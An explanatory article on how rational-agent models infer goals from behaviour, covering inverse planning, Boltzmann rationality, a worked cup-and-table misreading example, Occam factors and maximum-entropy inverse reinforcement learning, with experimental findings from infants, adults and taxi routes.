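# How rational-agent models infer what an agent was trying to do, and why they favour the explanation that wastes least effort

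## Explaining behaviour by a goal

Goal inference is the task of working out what an agent was trying to do from a record of what it did. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. People make such inferences all day without noticing, and computer scientists have written programs that make them explicitly. In much of this work, researchers assume that the agent was being roughly sensible and ask which goal would have made its behaviour sensible.

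A cup, a plate and a bowl are on a table, and someone tells an agent to take the cup to the kitchen. The agent takes all three. It may have understood the instruction but followed it badly, adding pointless work, or it may have taken the instruction to mean "clear the table" and done that perfectly well. The result is the same either way, but the first explanation calls for better control of the agent's movements and the second for a clearer instruction.

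An agent's *reading* of an instruction is the goal the agent thinks the instruction sets. "Clear the table" is a *demanding misreading* because it requires more than the speaker asked for.

### States, costs and planners

A *state* fully describes the situation at one moment: where the agent and each object are. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions that the observer saw. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the word the same way. In the cup example, τ begins with three objects on the table, ends with them in the kitchen, and includes every step between. An agent that went for the bowl first would produce a different τ, even though the kitchen would end up the same.

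Actions have *costs*, such as time, energy or distance. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied figures moving through small mazes and used simple costs. A step north, south, east or west costs one unit, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs one unit. No further costs are added once the figure reaches its goal. In this basic form, a *goal* is a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about.

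A *reward function* is more general. It gives each state or action a number, and the model treats the agent as trying to make the total large, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less, as in the definitions in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). A goal with costs is a special case, in which every step scores minus one until the cup is in the kitchen and zero afterwards. Rewards can also express preferences that a single goal cannot, such as that a clear table is worth a little and an unbroken plate a lot.

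A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states that never came up. A *planner* is the modelled process that turns a goal or a reward function into behaviour. Given the goal "cup in the kitchen", an ideal planner returns the way of getting the cup there that takes the least effort from wherever the agent is. The planner is part of the observer's model, and the observer need not assume that the agent contains anything like it.

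### Weighing one goal against another

Before watching anything, the observer has some opinion about which goals are plausible. That is the *prior*, P(g). The *likelihood*, P(τ | g), is the probability that the model gives the observed trajectory on the assumption that the goal is g. The *posterior*, P(g | τ), is the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the trajectory. For two candidate goals, Bayes' rule connects them in one line:

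P(g₁ | τ) / P(g₂ | τ) = [P(τ | g₁) / P(τ | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

After the observer sees the trajectory, the odds of g₁ against g₂ equal the odds beforehand times the *likelihood ratio*. If the observer first thought g₂ nine times as probable as g₁, and the trajectory is nine times as probable under g₁ as under g₂, the two goals are now equally probable.

Writing the rule with odds cancels the overall probability of the trajectory, so the observer can compare two goals without listing all the others. Even if one goal is far more probable than the other, both may be wrong. The likelihood is also easily mistaken for the probability of the goal. It is the probability that an agent clearing the table would act this way, and the observer needs a prior to work out how probable it is that an agent acting this way is clearing the table.

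Baker and colleagues use the same rule but condition every term on the environment. Whether a route is sensible depends on where the walls are, and the prior covers only goals the agent could achieve in that environment.

### The assumption of rational action

This leaves open where the likelihood comes from. No one has a table of how often agents that want a cup in the kitchen also carry a bowl. Some earlier programs for recognising plans needed such a table, either supplied in advance or estimated from a large body of recorded behaviour. Csibra and Gergely, in *Obsessed with goals*, call the step from action to goal an inverse problem, which an observer can solve only with further assumptions. Rational-agent models assume that agents tend to choose efficient means to their ends.

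In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, Dennett's well-known form of explaining behaviour by a goal, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the case requires.

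His rules for attributing desires also function partly as a prior. They let us attribute desires for survival, comfort and food without explanation, but require a special story before we attribute a bizarre or self-defeating one.

One worry is that Dennett's strategy works too easily. He applies it to thermostats, and he reports an electrician's remark that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. He mostly accepts the consequence, holding that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer in the fullest sense. Goal inference needs a much weaker claim. Saying that the agent read its instruction as "clear the table" means only that this goal, put through a planner, predicts what the agent did and what it would do with a different table. This leaves open whether the agent has beliefs in some deeper sense.

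Psychologists came to the same assumption by watching babies. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) used habituation, in which infants watch one event repeatedly until they lose interest and then see a changed version. Longer looking at the new version suggests that it surprised them. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes the display and reports the effect in infants as young as nine months. A small circle repeatedly approaches a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then take the rectangle away. In some trials the small circle goes straight across, and in others it makes the same jump as before.

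The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. If novelty alone held their attention, they should have looked longer at the straight path.

Csibra and Gergely explain the result by a *principle of rational action*, under which a goal explains an action if and only if the action appears to be the most justifiable one available towards that goal, given the physical constraints. The goal of reaching the large circle therefore explains the jump only while the rectangle is in place. This explanation involves only the action, the end state and the obstacle, so an infant could use it without attributing any thoughts to the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely call this outlook the *teleological stance*, but concede that their evidence cannot rule out that infants also attribute desires. Wagner and Carey's *12 month old infants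 represent probable endings of motion events* adds support from another laboratory for the claim that infants can work out the rational ending of a goal-directed movement.

By the age of five, children assume that people plan their actions to maximise utility, according to the research summarised by Liu and Spelke (2017), but it remains open whether infants' first understanding of agents centres on anything like that. Liu (2021) writes that infants in their first year represent goals, physical constraints and the costs of actions, among other things, but leaves open whether these form one coherent theory. The infant studies provide good evidence that the expectation of efficiency comes early, but little evidence about whether infants weigh goals in anything like the proportions given by Bayes' rule.

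The evidence from adults is more precise. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a figure moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and told them the figure was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A wall stuck up from the bottom edge of every maze. In some mazes it was solid, and in others it had a gap the figure could have gone through.

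When the figure went round a solid wall, viewers gave A and B similar ratings at first, since the path so far was essentially the shortest one to either. When the wall had a gap and the figure still went round, the rating for B dropped early on, because a figure heading for B would have gone through the gap. The figure moved identically in both mazes, but its path counted against B only when a shorter route to B was available. The sample was small. The experimenters had also told people to expect a goal, so the result shows how people reason when they already assume there is one, and in a very simple environment.

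Carrying the plate and the bowl is a detour of this kind. If the agent had wanted only to get the cup to the kitchen, it could have done so with less effort. If someone had glued the cup to the plate, carrying the plate would not have been a detour, and the observer would have learned nothing from it.

The same reasoning works when an observer sees only the result of someone's effort. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Anyone who walks into a room and finds one knows not to knock it down, because someone must have built it, and nobody would have taken that much trouble without caring about the result.

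### From the assumption to a computation

*Inverse planning* applies the intentional stance in reverse, using probabilities to infer goals from actions. The observer lists candidate goals, runs a model of a planner on each, calculates how probable the observed actions are under each goal, and applies Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already described this as inverting a probabilistic model of agents who tend to act rationally.

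The model's explanation depends on which goals are on the list. The 2009 paper opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. If the list contains only fixed destinations, the model can only treat her movement as erratic. If goals can change midway, she may have changed her mind, and if the list includes errands on the way to somewhere else, she may have just posted a letter. The researchers built a model for each of these options, and the one with changing goals best matched what viewers said in the maze experiment described above. Like the model limited to fixed destinations, an observer who never thinks of "clear the table" has to attribute what happened with the plate and the bowl to clumsiness.

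*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches a whole space of reward functions rather than a short list. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964, according to a lecture from McGill University (2024). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its modern form in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they also pointed out that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

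*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the basic formulation assumes the decision-maker takes only actions that maximise expected total reward. Under this assumption, one wasted step reduces a goal's likelihood to zero, so the bowl alone would rule out the goal of simply moving a cup. Real agents often waste steps, so most practical models let the planner make mistakes, but make mistakes that lose more reward less likely.

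### Three things called simple

Ng and Russell also wanted to infer the reward function, rather than just copy the behaviour, because "the reward function often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A policy has to cover every state, even when the reward function behind it may fit in a line. This is one thing people mean when they call an explanation simple, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

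A goal with a short description may still require a long course of action. "Clear the table" is three words and "take the cup from the table to the kitchen" is nine, but carrying everything off the table takes more steps than carrying only the cup.

Finally, a hypothesis can be simple in the sense that few outcomes satisfy it. Each of the three objects ends up either on the table or in the kitchen, so there are eight possible arrangements. "The cup is in the kitchen" is true in four of them, and "everything is in the kitchen" is true in one. A *permissive misreading* allows more outcomes than the speaker intended. For example, "move any one object" is satisfied by seven arrangements if moving more than one is also acceptable.

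The likelihood of a goal depends on the number of steps the agent takes, because the planner assigns most of the probability to ways of reaching the goal that take few steps. If the agent carries the cup to the kitchen through the garden instead of going directly, the likelihood of "cup in the kitchen" is lower, even though the cup arrives.

The likelihood of a goal also depends on how many outcomes would satisfy it, because the probabilities of all possible trajectories under any goal add up to one. Suppose the agent carries over only the cup, and the three objects are equally easy to carry. The goals "take the cup" and "move any one object" then require equally little work. But an agent with the second goal could just as well have brought the plate or the bowl, so the probability under that goal is divided among the three objects, and "take the cup" has the higher likelihood. Baker and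 colleagues describe the same trade-off in models of the planner: a model of a very erratic agent fits most paths moderately well and no path closely.

The length of a goal's description does not affect the likelihood, P(τ | g). The likelihood takes g as given, and the planner returns the same behaviour however long the description is. An observer who finds long-winded goals less plausible has to express that in the prior. The expectation that an agent told to move a cup was probably trying to move a cup also belongs in the prior. The instruction is a good reason to favour that goal before seeing what the agent did, but it does not explain the behaviour involving the plate and the bowl.

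## Comparing a simple reading with a broad misreading

The more effort the plate and the bowl took to carry, the more they count against the simple reading. Suppose that carrying one object to the kitchen takes 4 units of effort, carrying two takes 7 and carrying all three takes 10. The first 4 units include the walk, and each further object adds 3.

The agent has moved something in seven of the eight possible arrangements, which gives seven plans: three that move one object, three that move two, and one that moves all three. The example treats each plan as one trajectory, although a real agent could also vary its route or the order in which it carries the objects.

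The planner then needs a rule for how often an agent picks a plan that costs more than necessary. *Boltzmann rationality* is the assumption that an option's probability falls exponentially with its cost. For a plan τ that achieves the goal g,

P(τ | g) = exp(−βC(τ)) / Σ exp(−βC(τ′))

Here C(τ) is the cost of the plan, and the sum runs over every plan τ′ that achieves g, so the probabilities add up to one. Plans that do not achieve g have probability zero. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. At β = 0 the agent picks at random among the plans that achieve its goal, and at a very high β it almost always chooses the one with the lowest cost.

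This rule is common, though there are others. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole plans in which a simulated body picks up and places blocks. Baker and colleagues applied it to single steps through a maze.

### The cup, worked through

With β = 1, a plan that takes 4 units of effort has a weight of exp(−4), or 0.0183. A plan that takes 7 has a weight of 0.00091, and the plan that takes 10 has a weight of 0.000045. Four of the seven plans put the cup in the kitchen, and their weights add up to 0.0202. Dividing each of their weights by that total gives the "cup in the kitchen" column below. Each of the other columns is calculated the same way, using the plans that achieve its goal.

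| Plan | Cost | "Cup in the kitchen" | "Clear the table" | "Move any object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 4 | 0.907 | 0 | 0.317 |
| Plate only, or bowl only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.317 each |
| Cup and one other object | 7 | 0.045 each | 0 | 0.016 each |
| Plate and bowl | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| All three | 10 | 0.00225 | 1 | 0.0008 |

An agent that only wants the cup in the kitchen takes the cup alone about nine times in ten and takes all three objects about once in 445 times. An agent that wants to clear the table must take all three, so that plan has probability 1, even though it is the most tiring of the seven. If the agent takes all three objects, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 445 to 1 in favour of "clear the table".

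The figure is easier to follow one object at a time. For an agent that wants only the cup, bringing the plate takes 3 more units of effort whether or not it also brings the bowl, and the agent does it about 1 time in 21. The same is true of the bowl, so the agent brings both about 1 time in 445 (21.09 × 21.09). An observer watching the agent can multiply the odds by 21 when it takes the plate and by 21 again when it takes the bowl.

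Bayes' rule combines those odds with the observer's prior odds, which strongly favour the simple reading because the instruction asked for a cup. If the prior odds for the simple reading are 100 to 1, the posterior odds are 445 to 100 for the misreading, a probability of 0.82. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1, the probability of the misreading is only 0.31. So an observer with good grounds for thinking that agents of this kind misread such instructions less than once in 445 times should still attribute the moving of the plate and the bowl to poor execution. Both results assume that one of the two readings is right, and that the agent had no other reason to empty the table, such as a leak in the ceiling above it.

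### A misreading that does not need the extra steps

"Move any object" is a permissive misreading. It also looks broad, but a full kitchen and an empty table do not favour it over the simple reading. When the agent brings all three objects, the likelihood of "move any object" is 0.0008, against 0.00225 for the simple reading. When the agent brings only the cup, the likelihoods are 0.317 and 0.907. In both cases, the simple reading's likelihood is about 2.9 times as high.

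Carrying the plate and the bowl is unnecessary whether the agent had to move the cup or just any one object, so the extra work doesn't help distinguish the two goals. The simple reading, that the agent had to move the cup, is more probable only because an agent free to move anything would often have chosen the plate or the bowl instead.

Extra steps are therefore evidence for a misreading only if that misreading requires them. "Clear the table" requires both extra steps. "Take the cup and the plate" requires only one and does not explain why the bowl moved. Its likelihood when all three objects move is 0.047, which is 21 times that of the simple reading and 1/21 that of "clear the table".

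If the agent brought the plate and left the cup, the simple reading would have a likelihood of zero, which would favour the permissive misreading. But a single correct delivery is weak evidence that the agent knew it had to bring the cup. If the agent kept the same reading, chose afresh each time and brought only the cup on five occasions, the ratio would rise to about 190 to 1 in favour of the simple reading.

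### The excess-cost formula

The same calculation works for any set of plans and costs. Taking the logarithm of the Boltzmann rule gives

ln P(τ | g) = −βC(τ) − ln Σ exp(−βC(τ′))

The second term depends on the goal but not on what the agent did. For β above zero, it can go into a single quantity,

F(g) = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βC(τ′))

where the sum again runs over the plans that achieve g. Then

ln P(τ | g) = −β[C(τ) − F(g)]

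F(g) acts as a reference cost for the goal, and a trajectory's likelihood falls exponentially as its cost rises above F(g). At β = 1, the reference cost is 3.90 for "cup in the kitchen", 10 for "clear the table" and 2.85 for "move any object". Carrying all three objects has a cost of 10, which exceeds these by 6.10, 0 and 7.15 respectively.

The reference cost is never higher than the cost of the lowest-cost plan. The two are equal when only one plan achieves the goal, and each additional low-cost plan reduces the reference cost further. "Move any object" therefore has a lower reference cost than "cup in the kitchen", although the lowest-cost plan for each costs 4. The formula accounts for both wasted effort and the number of equally good alternatives.

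Programs for goal recognition often count only the wasted effort. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes the method of Ramírez and Geffner (2010), which finds the least-effort plan that includes all the observed actions and the least-effort plan that leaves out at least one of them. The more effort the first plan takes compared with the second, the less likely the goal. For "cup in the kitchen", the two plans take 10 and 4 units of effort. In the exponential rule used here, a difference of 6 corresponds to a factor of e⁶, or about 403. The full calculation gives 445 because it also counts the other ways of delivering the cup.

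The shortcut is useful because a realistic problem has far too many plans to add up. According to *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019), Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016) compromise by finding a limited number of the best plans for each goal and summing over those.

A program can also make the comparison while the agent is still acting. For each goal, one benchmark in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) adds the best way of finishing to the actions so far, then compares the total length with that of the best plan from the start. It assumes that every goal stays within reach, so it cannot account for a failure that the agent cannot undo, such as dropping the bowl and breaking it. The zeros in the table above have a similar weakness. If an agent meant to clear the table but gave up after the cup, its actions have probability zero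 under "clear the table", which is too harsh.

When two readings both allow the observed trajectory, its cost drops out of the comparison:

ln [P(τ | g₁) / P(τ | g₂)] = β[F(g₁) − F(g₂)]

The reading with the higher reference cost has the higher likelihood. In the example, every plan that clears the table also delivers the cup, and every plan that delivers the cup also moves an object. A stricter reading has fewer plans to sum over, so its reference cost is at least as high. Its likelihood is therefore also at least as high, provided the agent did everything the stricter reading requires.

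Likelihood alone can favour a goal that is too specific. If the model distinguished between different orders and routes, "carry the bowl, then the plate, then the cup, always passing to the left of the chair" would have a higher likelihood than "clear the table", provided the agent did exactly that. The longer reading is implausible, but its likelihood gives no reason to reject it.

### Coincidences and tailor-made goals

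MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, addresses this kind of problem for theories in general. He argues that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, follows from probability theory, because a theory that allows for many observations has to spread its probability over all of them, which leaves less for the one that occurred.

One example is a picture of a tree with part of a box showing on either side of the trunk. There could be one box behind the tree or two. If there are two, they happen to have the same height and colour. MacKay assumes 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colours, so the first coincidence has a probability of 1/20 and the second 1/16. The trunk also happens to hide the edges where the two boxes would end, which adds two more factors of about a half. The picture therefore favours one box by about 1,000 to 1, even if the observer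 initially thought one box and two boxes equally probable.

MacKay calls such a penalty an *Occam factor*. If a theory consists of many exclusive possibilities and the data rule out all but one, the factor is one divided by the number of possibilities. The plate and the bowl play the same role as the height and the colour. "Cup in the kitchen" does not specify what happens to the plate and the bowl, so their arrival in the kitchen requires two coincidences, each with a probability of 1 in 21.

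In MacKay's sense, a simpler theory makes narrower predictions, so "clear the table" is the simpler theory of the behaviour. The simple reading of the instruction allows a wider range of behaviour, so Occam's razor counts against it in this case.

Psychologists who study how people learn concepts from examples call a closely related effect the *size principle*. Suppose someone draws a number at random from a hidden set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and it is 60. The set could be the 10 multiples of ten or the 50 even numbers. The probability of drawing 60 is 1/10 from the multiples of ten and 1/50 from the even numbers, so the smaller set has five times the likelihood of the larger one. After three independent draws that fit both sets, it has 125 times the likelihood.

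The size principle applies only when the examples are drawn from the set. If someone picks numbers without regard to the set and then reports whether they belong to it, the size of the set makes no difference. Goal inference meets this condition because, in the model, the goal produces the behaviour. At β = 0, the Boltzmann rule reduces exactly to the size principle. Four plans deliver the cup and one clears the table, so the ratio is 4 to 1. At higher values of β, plans that take less effort count for more than plans that take more.

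Neither idea yet rules out the explanation that the agent had to pass to the left of the chair. MacKay's other example helps. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits the rule "add 4". It also fits a rule that cubes and squares the previous number, multiplies each result by a fraction and adds a third fraction. But those fractions could have been almost anything, so MacKay treats the second rule as one member of an enormous family and divides the family's probability among its members. The sequence then favours rules of the form "add n" over the cubic family by about forty million to one.

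An observer can likewise give each elaborate goal a low prior probability, because there are so many of them. The agent may well have had one of them in mind, but any particular one is unlikely. "Clear the table" has a much higher prior because people do ask for that, and an observer could have listed it as a possible goal before the agent moved.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a robot that learns a task from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text proposes explanations as short programs, and a planner scores them. Many programs can describe the same demonstration, so the search needs a prior. The score also depends on whether an explanation is specific enough to make the demonstration likely compared with plausible alternatives.

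One task is to put utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. The broader reading, "put the utensils in the pot", also fits the demonstrations, but the order would then be a coincidence. With only two utensils, the right order would come up by chance half the time, so one demonstration is weak evidence that the order matters. The system's success rate on new scenes was higher than that of planners that used the same kind of model without this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. This margin reflects the whole system, including repeated rounds of proposing better programs, so it does not show how much the preference for specific explanations contributed.

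### How much depends on β

The figure of 445 depends on setting β = 1, which was an arbitrary choice. In the cup example, the ratio in favour of "clear the table" is (1 + exp(3β))², where 3 is the effort required for each extra object and the square reflects that there are two extra objects.

| β | Probability of bringing all three, if the agent wants only the cup | Ratio of "clear the table" to the simple reading | Probability of "clear the table" if prior odds were 100 to 1 against | Ratio of the simple reading to "move any object" |
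|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 30 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.00225 | 445 | 0.82 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.000006 | 164,000 | 0.9994 | 3.0 |

"Clear the table" has the higher likelihood in every row. A higher β lets the extra work overturn a much stronger prior, but it does not change which reading the work favours. With prior odds of 100 to 1 against a misreading, an observer who assumes β = 0.5 concludes that the agent probably understood the instruction and did it badly. An observer who sees the same behaviour but assumes β = 2 is almost certain that the agent misread the instruction.

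In the last column, unlike the others, a delivery of the cup can never favour the simple reading over "move any object" by more than 3 to 1, however careful the agent is, because three single-object plans take equally little effort. Greater care makes wasted effort more informative, but it does not help an agent choose between equally good plans.

β also means nothing without a unit of cost, since only the product βC enters the formula. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every cost. An observer who picks β = 1 without deciding how much trouble it is to carry a bowl has not really assumed anything.

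The choice matters less with more evidence. If the agent empties the table on a second occasion, the ratio at β = 0.5 rises from 30 to about 900, enough to overcome prior odds of 100 to 1. This holds only if the two occasions are independent once the reading is fixed. If the agent's gripper were so wide that it always swept up whatever stood next to the cup, even a tenth occasion would add hardly any evidence to the first.

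### Whether people judge this way

Baker and colleagues tested whether people weigh detours against goals as a rational-agent model does. Their three models assume a fixed goal, a changing goal or a stop on the way, and all apply the Boltzmann rule to every step. They also tried a much cruder rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the figure moved towards on its last move.

The first of the three experiments is the maze experiment described earlier, in which people rated the goals while the figure was still on its way. In the second, 16 other people saw the whole path and then judged what the figure's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people predicted where a figure would go next time. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, corrected for the advantage that more flexible models have in fitting data.

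| Model | Goal while moving | Goal in hindsight | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule's high correlation in the first column is weak evidence for it, because all the models gave similar answers for most of the animations. The more informative animations were those in which the figure had passed up a gap in the wall and its latest moves suited goals A and B equally. The last-move rule rated the two goals about equally likely in these cases, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were still counting the detour as evidence against B several steps later.

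The third experiment is the most similar to the cup example. Viewers saw the same figure take between one and four paths to a visible goal, each from a different starting point. They then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. One path went directly to the goal, and the other went through a particular square on the way. Viewers who expected the second path had inferred that the figure wanted to visit that square, much as an observer in the cup example might infer that the agent wanted the bowl in the kitchen.

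People made this inference only when the earlier paths had been indirect. A path that bent around a wall did not count as indirect. People were more confident when the detours were larger and when they had seen more paths through the same square. The model with stops reproduced all of these results. If the figure had only a final goal, a long detour would require many chance steps, and repeated detours through one square would require the same accident several times. Baker and colleagues describe this as a Bayesian Occam's razor, in which a more complex goal has a lower prior and is favoured only if it explains enough more of the path to make up for that.

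Their best-fitting values of β give little support for a universal constant, since the right value depends on the task and on which goals the observer considers. In the first experiment, the model with a fixed goal fit best at β = 0.5, because it could account for detours only as noise, while the model with changing goals fit best at 2. In the second experiment, the model with changing goals fit best at 0.5, and in the third, the model with stops fit best at 5.

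All the participants came from one university's pool. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so there was no real agent whose goal a viewer could get right or wrong. The results are good evidence that people reason roughly as the model does in simple mazes, but they are no evidence that people or the model would correctly identify a real agent's goal.

In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) used an inverse-planning model in reverse, to choose movements for animated characters. In one scene, a robot helps a cube of cheese reach a coloured tile. When both characters simply followed their best plans, viewers could not tell whether the robot was helping or pursuing its own goal. The researchers then searched for movements that would make the model most confident that the robot was helping, and in the resulting animation the robot pushed the cheese to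 its tile and stepped back. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the relationship between two characters in animations made this way. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers used the model to find new movements and people interpreted them as it predicted. It also suggests that an agent with an audience may take extra steps just to make its goal clear.

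Shah and colleagues have moved the experiments from dots in mazes to bodies that handle objects. In one experiment, 60 people inferred goals and actions in block-building tasks. The model's plans had to respect the reach of two arms and the pull of gravity, and effort was measured as the kinetic energy of the movements. The model's inferences were close to people's, and closer than those of several rivals, including simple measures of distance and a version without physics. It still did better than the rivals when the researchers replaced kinetic energy with the number of steps in the plan, and the exact value of their version of β made little difference. The value of β matters a great deal in the cup example, because there the question is whether the evidence from the extra work is strong enough to overturn a particular prior.

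## Choosing a model of imperfect choice

The ratio of 445 to 1 in the cup example came from applying the Boltzmann rule to seven complete plans. An observer could instead apply the rule to each step the agent takes, or count nearly identical plans as one. Either choice changes the trajectory's likelihood, even if the costs and β stay the same.

### Luce's choice rule

The Boltzmann rule is a special case of a rule from mathematical psychology that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option o has a positive desirability, v(o), and a person picks it with probability

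P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

where the sum runs over all the options. Setting v(o) = exp(−βC(o)) gives the Boltzmann rule.

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. At β = 1, an agent that wants the cup in the kitchen is about 20 times as likely to take the cup alone as to take the cup and the plate, whether or not there is also a bowl on the table. This makes the rule easy to calculate with, but it predicts choices poorly when some options are almost the same.

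### One step at a time or the whole path at once

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the rule to single actions. In a state s, an agent with goal g takes action a with probability

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent would get by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. In the cup example, it is minus the combined effort of the action and the easiest way to finish afterwards. The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. If chance affects the outcomes of actions, the likelihood includes another factor, but this is the same under every goal and cancels from the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the action probabilities requires a policy that stays the same over time, and Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is pursuing reward and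 not exploring.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the rule once to the whole trajectory, as in the cup example. They derive it from the *principle of maximum entropy*. Suppose an observer knows only some averages about a driver's routes, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Under this principle, the observer chooses the most spread-out probability distribution over routes that matches those averages, because it adds no preferences beyond what the averages require. In that distribution, a route's probability is exponential in its reward, so routes with equal reward are equally probable.

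The two models can give different probabilities even in simple cases. Suppose an agent comes to a junction where left leads to one path and right leads to three, and all four paths cost the same. The trajectory-level model gives each path a probability of 0.25. In the action-level model, left and right are equally good first moves, so the left path has a probability of 0.5 and the three right paths share the other 0.5.

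This affects what an observer can infer. If the left path passes a window, the agent may have wanted to look out of it. An agent with a goal that requires the left path would go left with probability 1, so seeing it go left supports that goal by 4 to 1 in the trajectory-level model but by only 2 to 1 in the action-level model.

Ziebart and colleagues object that the action-level model compares paths only with the alternatives at each fork, a problem known as *label bias*. A path with few forks gets more probability than an equally good path with many, and the most probable path may not be the best one. If the left path takes half a unit more effort than each of the others and β = 1, the action-level model gives it a probability of 0.38 and each of the others 0.21. The trajectory-level model gives the left path 0.17 and each of the others 0.28.

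They compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each model learned the drivers' preferences from some of the trips and then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action-level | 77.3% | 50.4% |
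| Trajectory-level | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The trajectory-level model's predictions were only slightly better than the action-level model's. The difference in likelihood was larger: the trajectory-level model gave a typical route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-level model did. Some of that difference may be because Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model using a fixed set of reasonably good routes, so it spread probability over fewer alternatives. The results favour the trajectory-level model for experienced drivers who know the whole map, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that decides at each corner.

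### When actions have uncertain results

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, an agent can choose its actions but not its whole trajectory, which also depends on chance. Ziebart and colleagues still applied the trajectory-level rule as an approximation, multiplying each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of its chance events. They assumed that randomness had little effect on behaviour.

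*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that the calculation goes wrong when randomness matters because it averages the exponentials of the outcomes' values. One very good outcome can therefore outweigh several likely and terrible ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence chance.

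Suppose the agent can carry the cup the long way round for 4 units of effort, or take a shortcut across a wet floor. Half the time the shortcut takes 2 units, and half the time the agent slips and needs 10 units in total. The shortcut takes 6 units on average, so a sensible agent would usually avoid it. With β = 1, however, the trajectory-level rule treats the shortcut as if it took only 2.7 units and predicts that the agent will choose it 79% of the time. An observer using this rule would be surprised to see the agent go the long way round and might look for some other reason, even though the agent was only avoiding the risk of slipping.

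Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary entropy includes the unpredictability of the world as well as that of the agent, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. The *maximum causal entropy* model corrects this by including only the unpredictability of each action, given what the agent knows when it acts.

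With β included and no discounting, the model's values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the sum runs over the available actions. For a task with a fixed number of steps, a program starts at the last step and works backwards. The agent then takes each action with probability exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). V(s) is a "soft" version of the best available value. The higher β is, the closer it comes to the value of the best action. In the wet-floor example, the shortcut now has its true average cost of 6, and its probability drops to 12%.

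Gleave and Toyer prove that this model is identical to the trajectory-level model when each action has only one possible result. In that case, V at the starting state equals −F(g), where F(g) is the reference cost in the excess-cost formula. A program can therefore calculate the reference cost without listing every path.

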